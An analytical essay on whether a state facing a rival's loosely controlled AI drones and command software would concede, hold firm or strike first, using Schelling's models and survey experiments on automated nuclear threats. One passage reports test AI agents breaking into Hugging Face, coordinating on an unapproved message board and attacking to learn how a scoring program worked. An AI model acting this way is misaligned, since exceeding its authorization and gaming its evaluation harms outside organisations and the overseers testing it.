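# Preemption incentives against a rival's autonomous forces in a crisis

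## Forces that no one fully controls, and the crisis they create

When two states quarrel, one may try to make the other back down by making the quarrel dangerous for both. Artificial intelligence offers a new way to do this. A government could deploy AI-run drones and command software that it cannot fully control, say so openly, and count on the shared danger to make its rival give way. But the rival could instead attack the machines before they do harm, or loosen the controls on its own weapons so that they will fire even if its leaders are too slow to give the order. Strategists call a first strike preemptive if the attacker expects harm soon, and preventive if it expects harm later. It remains an open question when a deliberately created danger will make a rival retreat rather than strike.

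Very little research directly addresses preemption against a rival's autonomous forces in a crisis. Analysts have to draw on the large literature on nuclear crises and the smaller one on cyber attacks and drones. Evidence is thin even in the most closely related work. Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that researchers cannot yet assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, because militaries have barely begun to bring it into their nuclear systems.

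### Deterrence, compellence and chance

Deterrence means persuading someone not to start something by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. A warning that an invasion will bring nuclear retaliation is deterrence. Compellence, a term the American economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means persuading someone to stop what they are doing or undo what they have done. The United States practised compellence in 1962, when it demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to retreat in public.

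Both are hard to make credible when the harm would also fall on the threatener. Suppose a disputed prize is worth 1 to each side and each would lose 100 in a war. For "Leave or there will be war" to work, the rival must believe that the threatener would lose 100 over a prize of 1. Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was the threat that leaves something to chance, which works by creating a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control. He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper. Nobody jumps off on purpose, but a climber roped to a rival can walk down to where the footing is bad, and both may slip.

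With the numbers above, a 2 percent chance of war gives the rival an expected loss of 2 if it stays, compared with a loss of 1 if it leaves, so it should leave. More generally, the rival does better to leave when p × C > V, where p is the chance of disaster, C is the rival's loss if disaster happens, and V is the value of the prize to the rival. But the threatener faces the same 2 percent chance of war for as long as the rival stays. The threatener gains 1 if the rival leaves and loses 2 on average if it doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if its chance of success is better than two in three. All of this assumes that the danger stops when the rival gives way.

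Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recount how Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special duty regime early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which many observers read as an attempt to keep NATO out. They follow the political scientist Janice Stein in arguing that he played on uncertainty about whether he would use the weapons, and that the Biden administration responded by signalling the limits of its military aid to Ukraine more clearly. The administration still kept sending aid, so the threat worked only in part. It worked without any loss of control over machines, because Washington could not predict what Putin would do or where the war might push him.

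### Crisis stability

Raising the danger in a dispute is a much worse idea if one side thinks it could escape that danger by striking first. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when both think war is possible. Under Horowitz's description, two governments that want to avoid war should not feel pressured to strike preemptively, even during a crisis. War can still happen, but only if a government chooses to start it.

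Among nuclear states, stability in a crisis rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If a country's whole arsenal is bombers at three airfields, an enemy who destroys the airfields first has little left to fear. The country's leaders know this, so at the first bad news they will want the bombers in the air. If the weapons are instead on submarines that nobody can find, neither side needs to hurry. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, credit the threat of mutual destruction with leading Washington and Moscow to give preemption a smaller place in their nuclear war plans.

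Non-nuclear technology can weaken that arrangement. Trinkunas and Lin argue that cyber attacks and precise conventional weapons might cripple a retaliatory force, and that an attacker could expect the victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons. The potential victim faces a "use it or lose it" problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on an expert roundtable, describes how a state might feel compelled to fire weapons that it fears an AI-assisted enemy will soon find and destroy. One panelist argued that the time it takes to pass messages through diplomats and other human channels can itself calm a crisis. Leaders could lose decision time, which is the time left to choose after their staff have detected a warning, checked it and passed it up, and before the chance to choose is gone.

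### Losing control on purpose

Autonomous forces are weapons and command systems that can select actions, including attacks, without a human approving each one. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish supervised autonomy, where a person watches the system at work, from full autonomy, where nobody does for some period. They mostly had in mind older software that follows hand-written if-then rules. They also noted that systems that learn from data can pick up behaviour that neither their users nor their designers intended.

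A government can partly lose control of its autonomous forces through the orders it gives them. If it lets the machines fire on anything that fits a description, such as any vessel that jams them, instead of naming targets, they may operate under that order over a wide area and for weeks at a time. The broader this engagement authority, the more situations the machines will meet that no planner thought about. Recalling them may also be difficult. Drones that keep radio silence, or carry on with the mission when the link drops, will not reliably receive an order to come home, and an enemy who jams the link makes this worse. Finally, a learned system trained to keep a stretch of water closed may have learned that goal or only something close to it, and a government that skips the necessary testing will not know which.

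Manufactured risk is the danger of uncontrolled escalation that a state creates on purpose, here by fielding forces that no one fully controls. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control of its forces. In inadvertent escalation, a state does what it meant to do but crosses a rival's red line that it did not know about. A state that boasts of weak control is advertising the risk of accidental escalation, but machines that follow their orders perfectly can still cause inadvertent escalation.

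There are good reasons to doubt that any government would do this deliberately. Nuclear states have spent vast sums to avoid unintended escalation. Horowitz and colleagues expected cautious bureaucracies to be slow to hand high-risk tasks to machine learning, and Horowitz allows that the dangers of AI might make leaders more careful with it. But the 2019 paper warned that states might automate nuclear launch, or threaten to, because they believed it would give them a coercive advantage. According to both works, the governments with the least faith in their second strike are also likely to accept the most risk from automation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter, a Cold War system for ordering retaliation if the leadership fell silent, is a partial precedent, and some survey evidence suggests that automated threats impress the people who face them.

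A government that tried this might also misjudge how much risk it was creating. Horowitz observes that when a technology is new, people tend to think it works better than it does. Leaders who believe they have created a 2 percent risk may have created a 10 percent risk, and they would have no record of past crises to check their estimate against.

Working AI systems have already acted outside their authorization, though none of the known cases from the summer of 2026 involved weapons. The best documented case began in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages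 and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These were software agents being tested by their makers, and the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a military system would exceed its limits. But they show that developers can try to contain systems with real access to the outside world and fail.

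### The strait

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, both claim a strait. B has patrol ships there, and A wants them out. A deploys several hundred armed aerial and underwater drones, along with command software that assigns them targets and can fire missiles from A's coast. A then announces that it cannot rule out escalation by these forces if B's ships stay. A real government might suspect a bluff, but here B believes the announcement.

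A few steps could lead from there to catastrophe. A drone treats jamming from one of B's ships as an attack and sinks the ship. B's other ships shoot down the drones around them. The command software classifies this as the start of a general assault and fires on a radar station on B's coast. If B also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, its leaders have just lost part of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which a state orders and restrains its nuclear weapons. They don't know whether A intended the strike, and no one in A's government decided on it or on sinking the ship. Trinkunas and Lin identify this mixing of conventional and nuclear warning as a hazard when satellites are attacked, and a shared radar would raise the same problem.

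B has four basic responses, some of which it can combine:

- It can concede and withdraw its ships. It then loses the strait.
- It can hold firm, keeping its ships in place and leaving the drones alone. It then runs the waiting risk, R, which is the chance that A's autonomous forces set off a catastrophe under those conditions.
- It can try a disabling attack, using cyber means, jamming, sabotage or physical strikes to stop A's forces from working without aiming at a wider war. The strike risk, F, is the chance that the attempt itself sets off the catastrophe.
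- It can loosen control of its own forces through pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates or machines, in advance, the authority to use force without a fresh order from the top.

A's limited ability to recall its drones makes its threat easier to believe, because A could not call them off even if it wanted to back down. But for the same reason, B's withdrawal may not end the danger. Schelling's threat gives the rival a reason to yield only to the extent that yielding makes it safer, so each step A takes that makes its forces harder to recall reduces what B gains by conceding.

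### What governments have promised about human control

Most existing promises cover only nuclear weapons. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (July 2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" appears to extend this commitment beyond the launch order to the warning and analysis behind it. The three states also committed to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, and they rejected irresponsible nuclear rhetoric meant for coercion or blackmail. The document was a working paper for a treaty conference and created no inspections.

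China agreed to narrower language two years later. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed in November 2024 the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. The readout's sentence covers the decision but not the steps that inform it.

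Russia has made no comparable pledge. Horowitz lists France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia, as having said that they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. This slightly overstates what the four promised, which was human control, and that still leaves room for AI to advise the humans. Russia joined the other four in January 2022 in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and it has since repeated that statement without adding one on human control.

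The repetition came at a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, after a poor year for nuclear agreements. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February with no successor, and that the year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. The summit declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *From declaration to feasibility*, found the nuclear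 language modest and non-committal but still welcome.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seem to have gone further in their own meeting. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), which would extend to conventional forces. The Chinese account was vaguer. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI so that it always stays under human control. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

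State A could sign the nuclear pledges and still send its drones into the strait, because the drones carry no nuclear weapons. It could probably comply with Bessent's statement too, because a human officer would order the launch and the escalation would come afterwards. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. That would rule out A's forces, if the two governments ever agreed on what counts as major and who would check.

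## What a state hopes to gain from the risk

State A wants B's ships out of the strait without a fight, but B may not believe a threat of war that would hurt A as badly as B. A might field forces that no one fully controls because they could make such a threat believable when a human leader could not.

### Chicken and tied hands

Theorists often model this kind of dispute as the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. With the stakes from the earlier example, a prize worth 1 and a war that costs each side 100, the results are as follows, with A's result first:

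| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Neither driver has a move that is always best. If A expects B to drive straight, A should swerve, and if A expects B to swerve, A should drive straight. Each driver therefore tries to shape what the other expects. One way is for A to pull off the steering wheel and throw it out of the window while B is watching. B can then only choose between losing 1 and losing 100. The trick fails if B doesn't see it, or if B has just thrown out a steering wheel too.

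Political scientists call this tying one's hands, which means making it impossible or very damaging to back out of a threat. Schelling brought the idea into foreign policy from the economics of bargaining, as the political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in the *Introduction* (2025) to his book *Untied Hands*. Two of the tools Reiter describes are automatic commitment and brinkmanship. In an automatic commitment, a state gives a machine the decision to carry out a threat, and crossing a known line triggers it. Brinkmanship is a threat that leaves something to chance. A's forces in the strait would combine the two. An order to treat jamming as an attack is an automatic commitment if B knows about it. The chance that the command software misclassifies a skirmish as a general assault adds an element of brinkmanship.

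Most ways of tying hands leave the final decision to a person. A general with launch authority can refuse to use it, and a president who has staked his reputation on a threat may still prefer humiliation to nuclear war. A leader could pretend not to care about the losses, but Reiter (2025) concludes in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* that feigned madness does not work. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a computer, by contrast, does not factor in how costly or irrational a nuclear launch would be unless someone has programmed it to. Reiter, though a critic of the theory, agrees on this point, writing in a line they quote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

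A little algebra shows how much this could add to a threat. Let q be the chance, in B's eyes, that A has really handed the decision to a machine. Let m be the chance that the machine would carry out the threat if B crossed the line, and h the chance that a human leader would. B then puts the danger of crossing at

qm + (1 − q)h

and automation has added q(m − h). If q is 30 percent, m is 90 percent and h is 10 percent, the danger rises from 10 percent to 34 percent. B does not have to be sure that the machine is switched on. But automation adds very little if B already expects the human leader to go through with it, or if B doubts that the machine will work.

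Raising q is difficult in practice. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a government would be unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A government could also bluff to get the benefit of an automated threat without the risk. It could try to overcome doubts by testing the system, or by making public statements that would embarrass it if they proved false. In the strait, B believes A, so q is close to 1, but anything A reveals to convince B that the machines are real may also help B attack them.

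### Leaders who keep their hands free

Reiter doubts that governments want to do any of this. He thinks leaders will give up some credibility to keep the freedom to stay out of what he calls the wrong war, one that would do them far more harm than the dispute is worth. In his view, they would rather strengthen a threat by sinking costs, which means paying in advance for something that shows they are serious but leaves them free to back down. The political scientist James Fearon argued instead that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs when they can, although tying their hands makes war more likely.

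Reiter's evidence comes mainly from Cold War crises. He claims that since 1945 no state has deliberately created a risk of inadvertent war to gain an advantage, and that fear of such a war has almost never won a concession. Schelling explained the Cuban missile crisis as brinkmanship, but Reiter considers that crisis much less dangerous than most people believe. He also denies that Perimeter let a computer start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to act.

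In *Untied Hands* (2025), a short article with the same title as the book, Reiter finds the same pattern in more recent crises. He thinks the belligerents carefully controlled escalation in the clashes between India and Pakistan and in the fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States. He expects that governments will likewise refuse to let computers, including those with AI, decide to start wars.

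A record without disaster is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If each of twenty crises had carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all twenty unharmed would still have been 67 percent. The true figure may not be 2 percent, but survival alone can't rule it out. Reiter has better evidence in the archives, which record what leaders intended and how they tried to keep control. But if no state has ever seriously tried brinkmanship, they contain little evidence of how a rival would respond to it.

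Reiter thinks some of the tools for tying hands would work, and that leaders avoid them for exactly that reason. He allows that leaders will sometimes tie their hands in narrow circumstances, and as loosely as they can. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch, but they suggest that a government might do it if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, expected AI to make conventional war too fast for it to keep up, or was losing a war and willing to gamble.

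Reiter's objection is therefore strongest as a forecast that few rivals will ever face a threat like A's. It also suggests that A, if it went ahead, would commit itself as little as possible and keep some way of recalling its drones. If B learned of this, it would have reason to think that A could still back down.

### Whether nuclear threats coerce

An older dispute is whether nuclear threats win concessions at all. In a 2017 book combining statistics with case studies, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. Their explanation was that hardly anyone believes a government that threatens nuclear war to take something from someone else. Sceptics often cite the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change, but India fought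 back.

Matthew Kroenig, among others, thinks nuclear weapons can give a state leverage. He argued in a 2018 book that the side with the superior arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run more risk in a crisis. David Logan has since disputed this. If Kroenig is right, A gains leverage only when it would lose less than B in a nuclear war, and fielding autonomous drones would not change how much A stood to lose.

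Automation is more likely to help a state coerce its rivals if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that threats fail because nobody believes a leader would carry them out. Taking the decision away from the leader might then make the threats succeed. There is no record of a state using an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with experiments.

### The Estonia experiments

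Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine a crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine has formally ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is committed to defend. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

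In one version of the story, Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on. These details set q at or near 1 in the formula above.

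The respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in using missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat, which measured its effectiveness. Finally, they estimated the chance that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line. The table compares the results for the automated and human-controlled threats.

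| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39 percent for both) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower (20 percent strongly opposed, against 10.9 percent) | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
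| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The public results give the theory its best support. In both studies, people thought Russia was more likely to carry out the threat if a machine controlled the launch. Even so, 42 to 47 percent of respondents in the first study supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that many felt bound by the promise to Estonia or thought Russia was bluffing. In their August 2026 article, they call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

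These effects would probably be smaller in a real crisis, where the target would have no confirmed report that the system is on. If people had thought it only 50 percent likely that the machine was in charge, the formula would reduce the 12.3 points to about 6. This rough calculation assumes that people weigh probabilities according to the formula.

The second study removed the sentence in the automated version stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a real system might well include an override. Without that sentence, people were still less willing to cross the line when the system was automated, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps people give way only when they are sure that no human can intervene. The two studies can't establish that, because one significant result and one insignificant result in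 the same direction may differ only by chance.

All the respondents first read a vaguer warning that did not explicitly mention nuclear use, and on average they found it less credible and less effective than the explicit threats that followed. In the strait, A announced only that it "cannot rule out escalation", which is closer to the vague warning than to Putin's ultimatum. A should therefore not expect the full effect measured in the experiments for an explicit threat with a clear trigger.

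Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to work against the coercer by making Russia seem more threatening, raising support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. The public studies found no significant effect on any of these. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that opinions had little room left to move, since an explicit nuclear threat already made Russia seem very threatening. They conclude that automating a threat does less harm to the coercer than they had expected, at least compared with making the same threat under human control. Explicit threats did make people see Russia as more threatening and want more military spending than the vague warning did, so a government that moved from hints to an automated ultimatum would still provoke both reactions.

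### Why the MPs gave way

MPs are closer than the public to the people who would decide, and their answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent whether a person or a machine controlled the launch, yet they were about nine percentage points less willing to cross the line when a machine controlled it.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, the first of which is uncertainty. An MP might guess 39 percent in both cases but feel much less sure of the guess about the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God even without being sure God exists, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is unlimited. Similarly, an MP might accept the limited loss from backing down to avoid even an uncertain chance of nuclear war.

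This explanation assumes that MPs who back down only when the machine is in charge dislike not knowing the odds. Many people do, but expected loss alone would not produce that choice. If an MP thinks the true figure could equally be 9 percent or 69 percent, the average danger of crossing the line is still 39 percent. The study did not report how confident the MPs were in their estimates, so the explanation is only a plausible guess.

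The second explanation is political. MPs may have thought they could justify a retreat to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented automated launch system. If so, automation made them more willing to concede because conceding was less embarrassing, even if they thought war no more likely. But a leader could also use the system's novelty to justify attacking it, by telling voters that no responsible government would leave it running.

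The sample is also small, so a change of nine percentage points among the 117 MPs is a net change of about ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale from support to opposition, the average moved by only 0.18 points. Each MP read both versions of the threat in random order, which makes small differences easier to detect but also draws attention to the contrast between the versions. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that such designs give valid results.

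The MPs' answers partly support each side of the dispute over nuclear coercion. The MPs were more willing to give way over an offensive nuclear threat, which Sechser and Fuhrmann would not have expected. But if nuclear threats fail because leaders don't find them credible, automation did not solve that problem. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from this evidence that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited".

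### The missing option

In the game of chicken, a driver can swerve or drive straight, but a state facing an automated launch system can also try to disable it. The article's outcome questions covered crossing the line, the likelihood of nuclear use, the risk of accidents, and attitudes to Russia and to defence policy. None covered whether Britain or NATO should disable the launch system. The closest was a question in the first study about other military action to help Estonia, but the answers would not have shown whether anyone wanted to attack the launch computers.

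The experiments therefore measured deterrence without offering preemption as an option. Some respondents who opposed crossing the line may have wanted to concede, while others may have wanted to sabotage the system first and then defend Estonia. A survey with only one forceful option counts both groups as deterred.

In the first study's answers about accidents, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it did not. Backing down removes only the difference between the risk of crossing and the risk of not crossing, and on average automation did not increase that difference. If people had only compared the danger of defying Russia with the danger of obeying it, automation would have given them no extra reason to obey.

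Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a greater fear of accidents might encourage the target to back down. That could be right if everyone expects Russia to switch the system off once NATO has given way. But if the system stays on, the danger of an accident continues after the concession, and disabling the system becomes more attractive. Whether B should strike depends on how the risk of waiting compares with the risk of striking and with what B would lose by conceding.

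A physical attack on the launch system would also have been very dangerous in the scenario, because Russia had set the system to fire if it detected missiles or strike aircraft, the weapons NATO would probably use to destroy it. That leaves cyber attack and sabotage, but the scenario did not tell respondents whether the system would shut down or launch if it lost contact with its sensors.

The results are hard to apply to A's forces in the strait, which are spread across hundreds of drones, most of them conventionally armed. B could sink or jam some of these drones without automatically setting off a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that their findings "may suggest something" about conventional threats, and they leave that question to future research. They also consider automated drones much less dangerous than automated nuclear launch. B might therefore be less frightened than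 the British respondents, and it would have more ways to attack.

A better experiment would offer only some respondents a third choice, such as a cyber attack on the launch system with a stated chance of failure. If a smaller share of that group backed down, the difference would show how much of the measured deterrence depended on respondents not having that choice.

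## When striking first beats waiting or conceding

B can also attack A's drones, an option Schwartz and Horowitz did not offer their respondents. Such an attack could be preemptive, preventive or both.

### What counts as preemption

A preemptive attack is one a state launches because it expects serious harm soon and believes it will fare better by acting first. Without the expectation of harm, the attack is aggression, and a state that would gain nothing by acting first has no reason to hurry. People often confuse preemption with the other actions in this table.

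| Action | What prompts it | Example in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive attack | Harm seems close, and waiting would make it worse | B jams the drones because one might fire any day |
| Preventive attack | A danger is likely to grow later | B bombs the factory before A has built the drones |
| Launch on warning | Sensors report that an enemy attack is already under way | B fires its missiles when radar shows A's missiles in flight |
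| Disarming first strike | Any motive, but the aim is to destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate | B attacks A's nuclear forces |

A state that launches on warning believes it is answering an attack that has already begun, but if the warning is false, it has started the war. Trinkunas and Lin list launch on warning among the policies a government might adopt when new technology threatens its nuclear forces. A disarming first strike differs in its target, and a state could carry one out for preemptive, preventive or purely aggressive reasons. B's attack on the drones would not be a disarming strike, but A might mistake it for one if the same command software also served A's nuclear forces.

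The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that preemption and prevention have the same cause. In both cases, power is about to shift far and fast, and the state that stands to gain cannot convincingly promise not to exploit its new position. The other state may then prefer to fight before the shift. A's promises are even less convincing because its government does not fully control its drones. Even if B trusted that government completely, it would have little reason to rely on a promise that the drones will not fire.

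In the textbook case of preemption, the attacker believes that an enemy government has decided to strike. B instead fears an accidental attack on an unknown date. Striking first would still count as preemption, because the machines are in place and could fire tomorrow, but B has no evidence that any particular attack is coming. The danger may be just as great next month as it is this week, so B's reasons for striking are also partly preventive.

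### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of attack can increase the other's until it causes a war that nobody wanted. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may fear that the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may guess this and expect the householder to shoot first. Each further round of guessing seems to add a reason to fire.

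To test this, Schelling built a model of two states. Peace is worth 1 to each. A surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. In his main example h is 0.5, so both sides prefer peace. He then gives each side a chance, P, of attacking when it should not. The cause might be irrationality, a hidden preference for war, or a mistake that launches the attack. Both sides know both figures.

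Now take a state whose rival has a chance P of attacking anyway:

- Holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph. The state enjoys peace unless the rival surprises it.
- Attacking is worth (1 − P)h. The state wins if the rival was at peace, and gets 0 if the rival attacked too.

Holding back is better whenever P is below 1 − h, which is 50 percent in Schelling's example. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, both choose to hold back, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 percent. If one side's chance rises to 80 percent, the other has good reason to attack. The first side knows this, so both attack. Schelling was looking for a gradual spiral, but in this example fear either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain.

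Schelling's P can stand for the kind of risk A is creating. A raises the chance of an accidental attack to frighten B out of the strait, but if that chance exceeds the limit, B has a reason to attack, and A has a reason to attack before B does. *The Strategy of Conflict* covers the threat that leaves something to chance and surprise attack in neighbouring chapters, and the two ideas have opposite implications for whether A should raise the risk. One explanation is that each leaves out an option. Schelling's account of the threat concentrates on whether the rival presses on or backs away, not on whether it attacks first, and his model of surprise attack doesn't let either side concede.

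The limit on P also depends on how much surprise helps the attacker. If h were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a 10 percent chance of a mistaken attack would be enough to make both sides strike. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its rival, or even by paying for the rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one partner should buy a padlock for the other if the other can't afford one.

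Fear can build up gradually if each side responds to danger by becoming a little more likely to attack. Schelling argued that a rational government responds in much this way when it adjusts its warning system. The system's crew may miss a bomber, or mistake a seagull for one and start a war. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, so a worried government will accept weaker evidence of an attack. This raises its chance of a false alarm, which gives its rival more reason to worry.

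Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side adds half a percentage point of danger for every extra point from its rival. An initial rise of 1 point on one side then grows to about 1.33 points and stops. If each side adds 1.2 points instead, each increase is larger than the one before, and the danger has no stable level.

False alarms can have ordinary causes. Trinkunas and Lin retell a case from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, in which a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, during the Cuban missile crisis. The alert spread to other bases, and an airfield in Wisconsin sounded the wrong alarm, which signaled the start of a war. An officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

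Both sides would be safer if each demanded more evidence before acting, but Schelling saw that neither could easily check whether the other did. The evidence a side demands depends on its rule about how long to wait for confirmation and what risks to accept in an emergency, and outsiders cannot observe that rule. In autonomous forces the rule would be in the software, so B could photograph every one of A's drones and still not know how much provocation would make them fire.

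### B's choice in numbers

Schelling's model has no option to concede. The calculation below adds one as an illustration and does not come from the literature.

Let V be the value of B's position in the strait, and let L be what B loses in a catastrophe, in addition to the position itself. R is the waiting risk and F is the strike risk, as before. B's options are worth:

- Holding firm: (1 − R)V − RL
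- Disabling the drones: (1 − F)V − FL
- Conceding: 0

The first two expressions have the same form, so B should disable the drones rather than hold firm whenever F is below R. It should concede only if both risks are greater than V/(V + L), the largest chance of catastrophe that B should accept to keep its position.

Suppose V is 1 and L is 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If R is 10 percent, B's options compare as follows.

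| B's option | Total chance of catastrophe | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0 | 0 |
| Hold firm | 10 percent | −1.10 |
| Disable, with F at 3 percent | 3 percent | 0.37 |
| Disable, with F at 8 percent | 8 percent | −0.68 |
| Disable, with F at 3 percent and a 4 percent risk left over | 6.9 percent | −0.44 |

B strikes when F is 3 percent and no risk remains afterwards, but concedes when F is 8 percent. In the last row, the strike misses some of the machines, so B still faces a 4 percent chance of catastrophe afterwards. Combined with an F of 3 percent, this brings the total risk to 6.9 percent, which is above the threshold, so B concedes. B therefore chooses a disabling attack only if it is both safe to carry out and thorough.

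A can raise R by giving its drones looser orders, but once R has passed the threshold, raising it further does not make B prefer conceding to striking. That choice depends on F, which depends on factors such as how many of the drones B can find and what they do when they lose contact. A threat that is fully credible and frightening enough to stop B from holding firm can therefore still provoke B to attack.

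B's best choice also depends on the stakes. If B would lose 100 in a catastrophe instead of 20, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, and B should concede even when F is 3 percent. A threat that could end in nuclear war can therefore deter even a strike that looks fairly safe. But if B's position is worth 5 and L is 20, the threshold rises to 20 percent. B would then strike with F at 8 percent, and even holding firm would be better than conceding. A is most likely to succeed when it demands something that B does not value highly.

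B's margin for striking is also small. In the original example the attack is worth only 0.37, so a diplomatic loss of 0.4, perhaps from allies who object, would make B concede. B would also have to estimate F from very little evidence before acting.

Finally, conceding is worth 0 only if it ends the danger. Schelling describes a driver who, threatened by an armed hitchhiker, floors the accelerator and says he will kill them both unless the man throws his gun out of the window. The danger lasts until the hitchhiker has understood and obeyed and the driver has slowed down. A's drones may take much longer to stand down. If B's withdrawal left a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, conceding would be worth −0.8. B would then do better to strike even with F at 8 percent, because a clean strike would be worth −0.68.

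### Striking early and reasons to wait

So far R has covered the whole crisis, but in practice the risk builds up day by day. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over thirty days, B faces a risk of about 0.35 percent each day. Striking on the first day with F at 3 percent is worth 0.37. If B plans to wait ten days before striking, it faces a 3.5 percent risk before the attack begins, which brings the total risk to 6.3 percent and the value of the plan to −0.33. Any plan to wait more than about five days before striking is worse than conceding immediately.

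If B waits ten days and nothing goes wrong, striking is again worth 0.37, because the risk of those ten days has passed. A government that expects to strike eventually therefore has a reason to strike now, since delay would add the risk of waiting to the risk of striking. That reason is stronger if A is still adding drones or learning to hide them.

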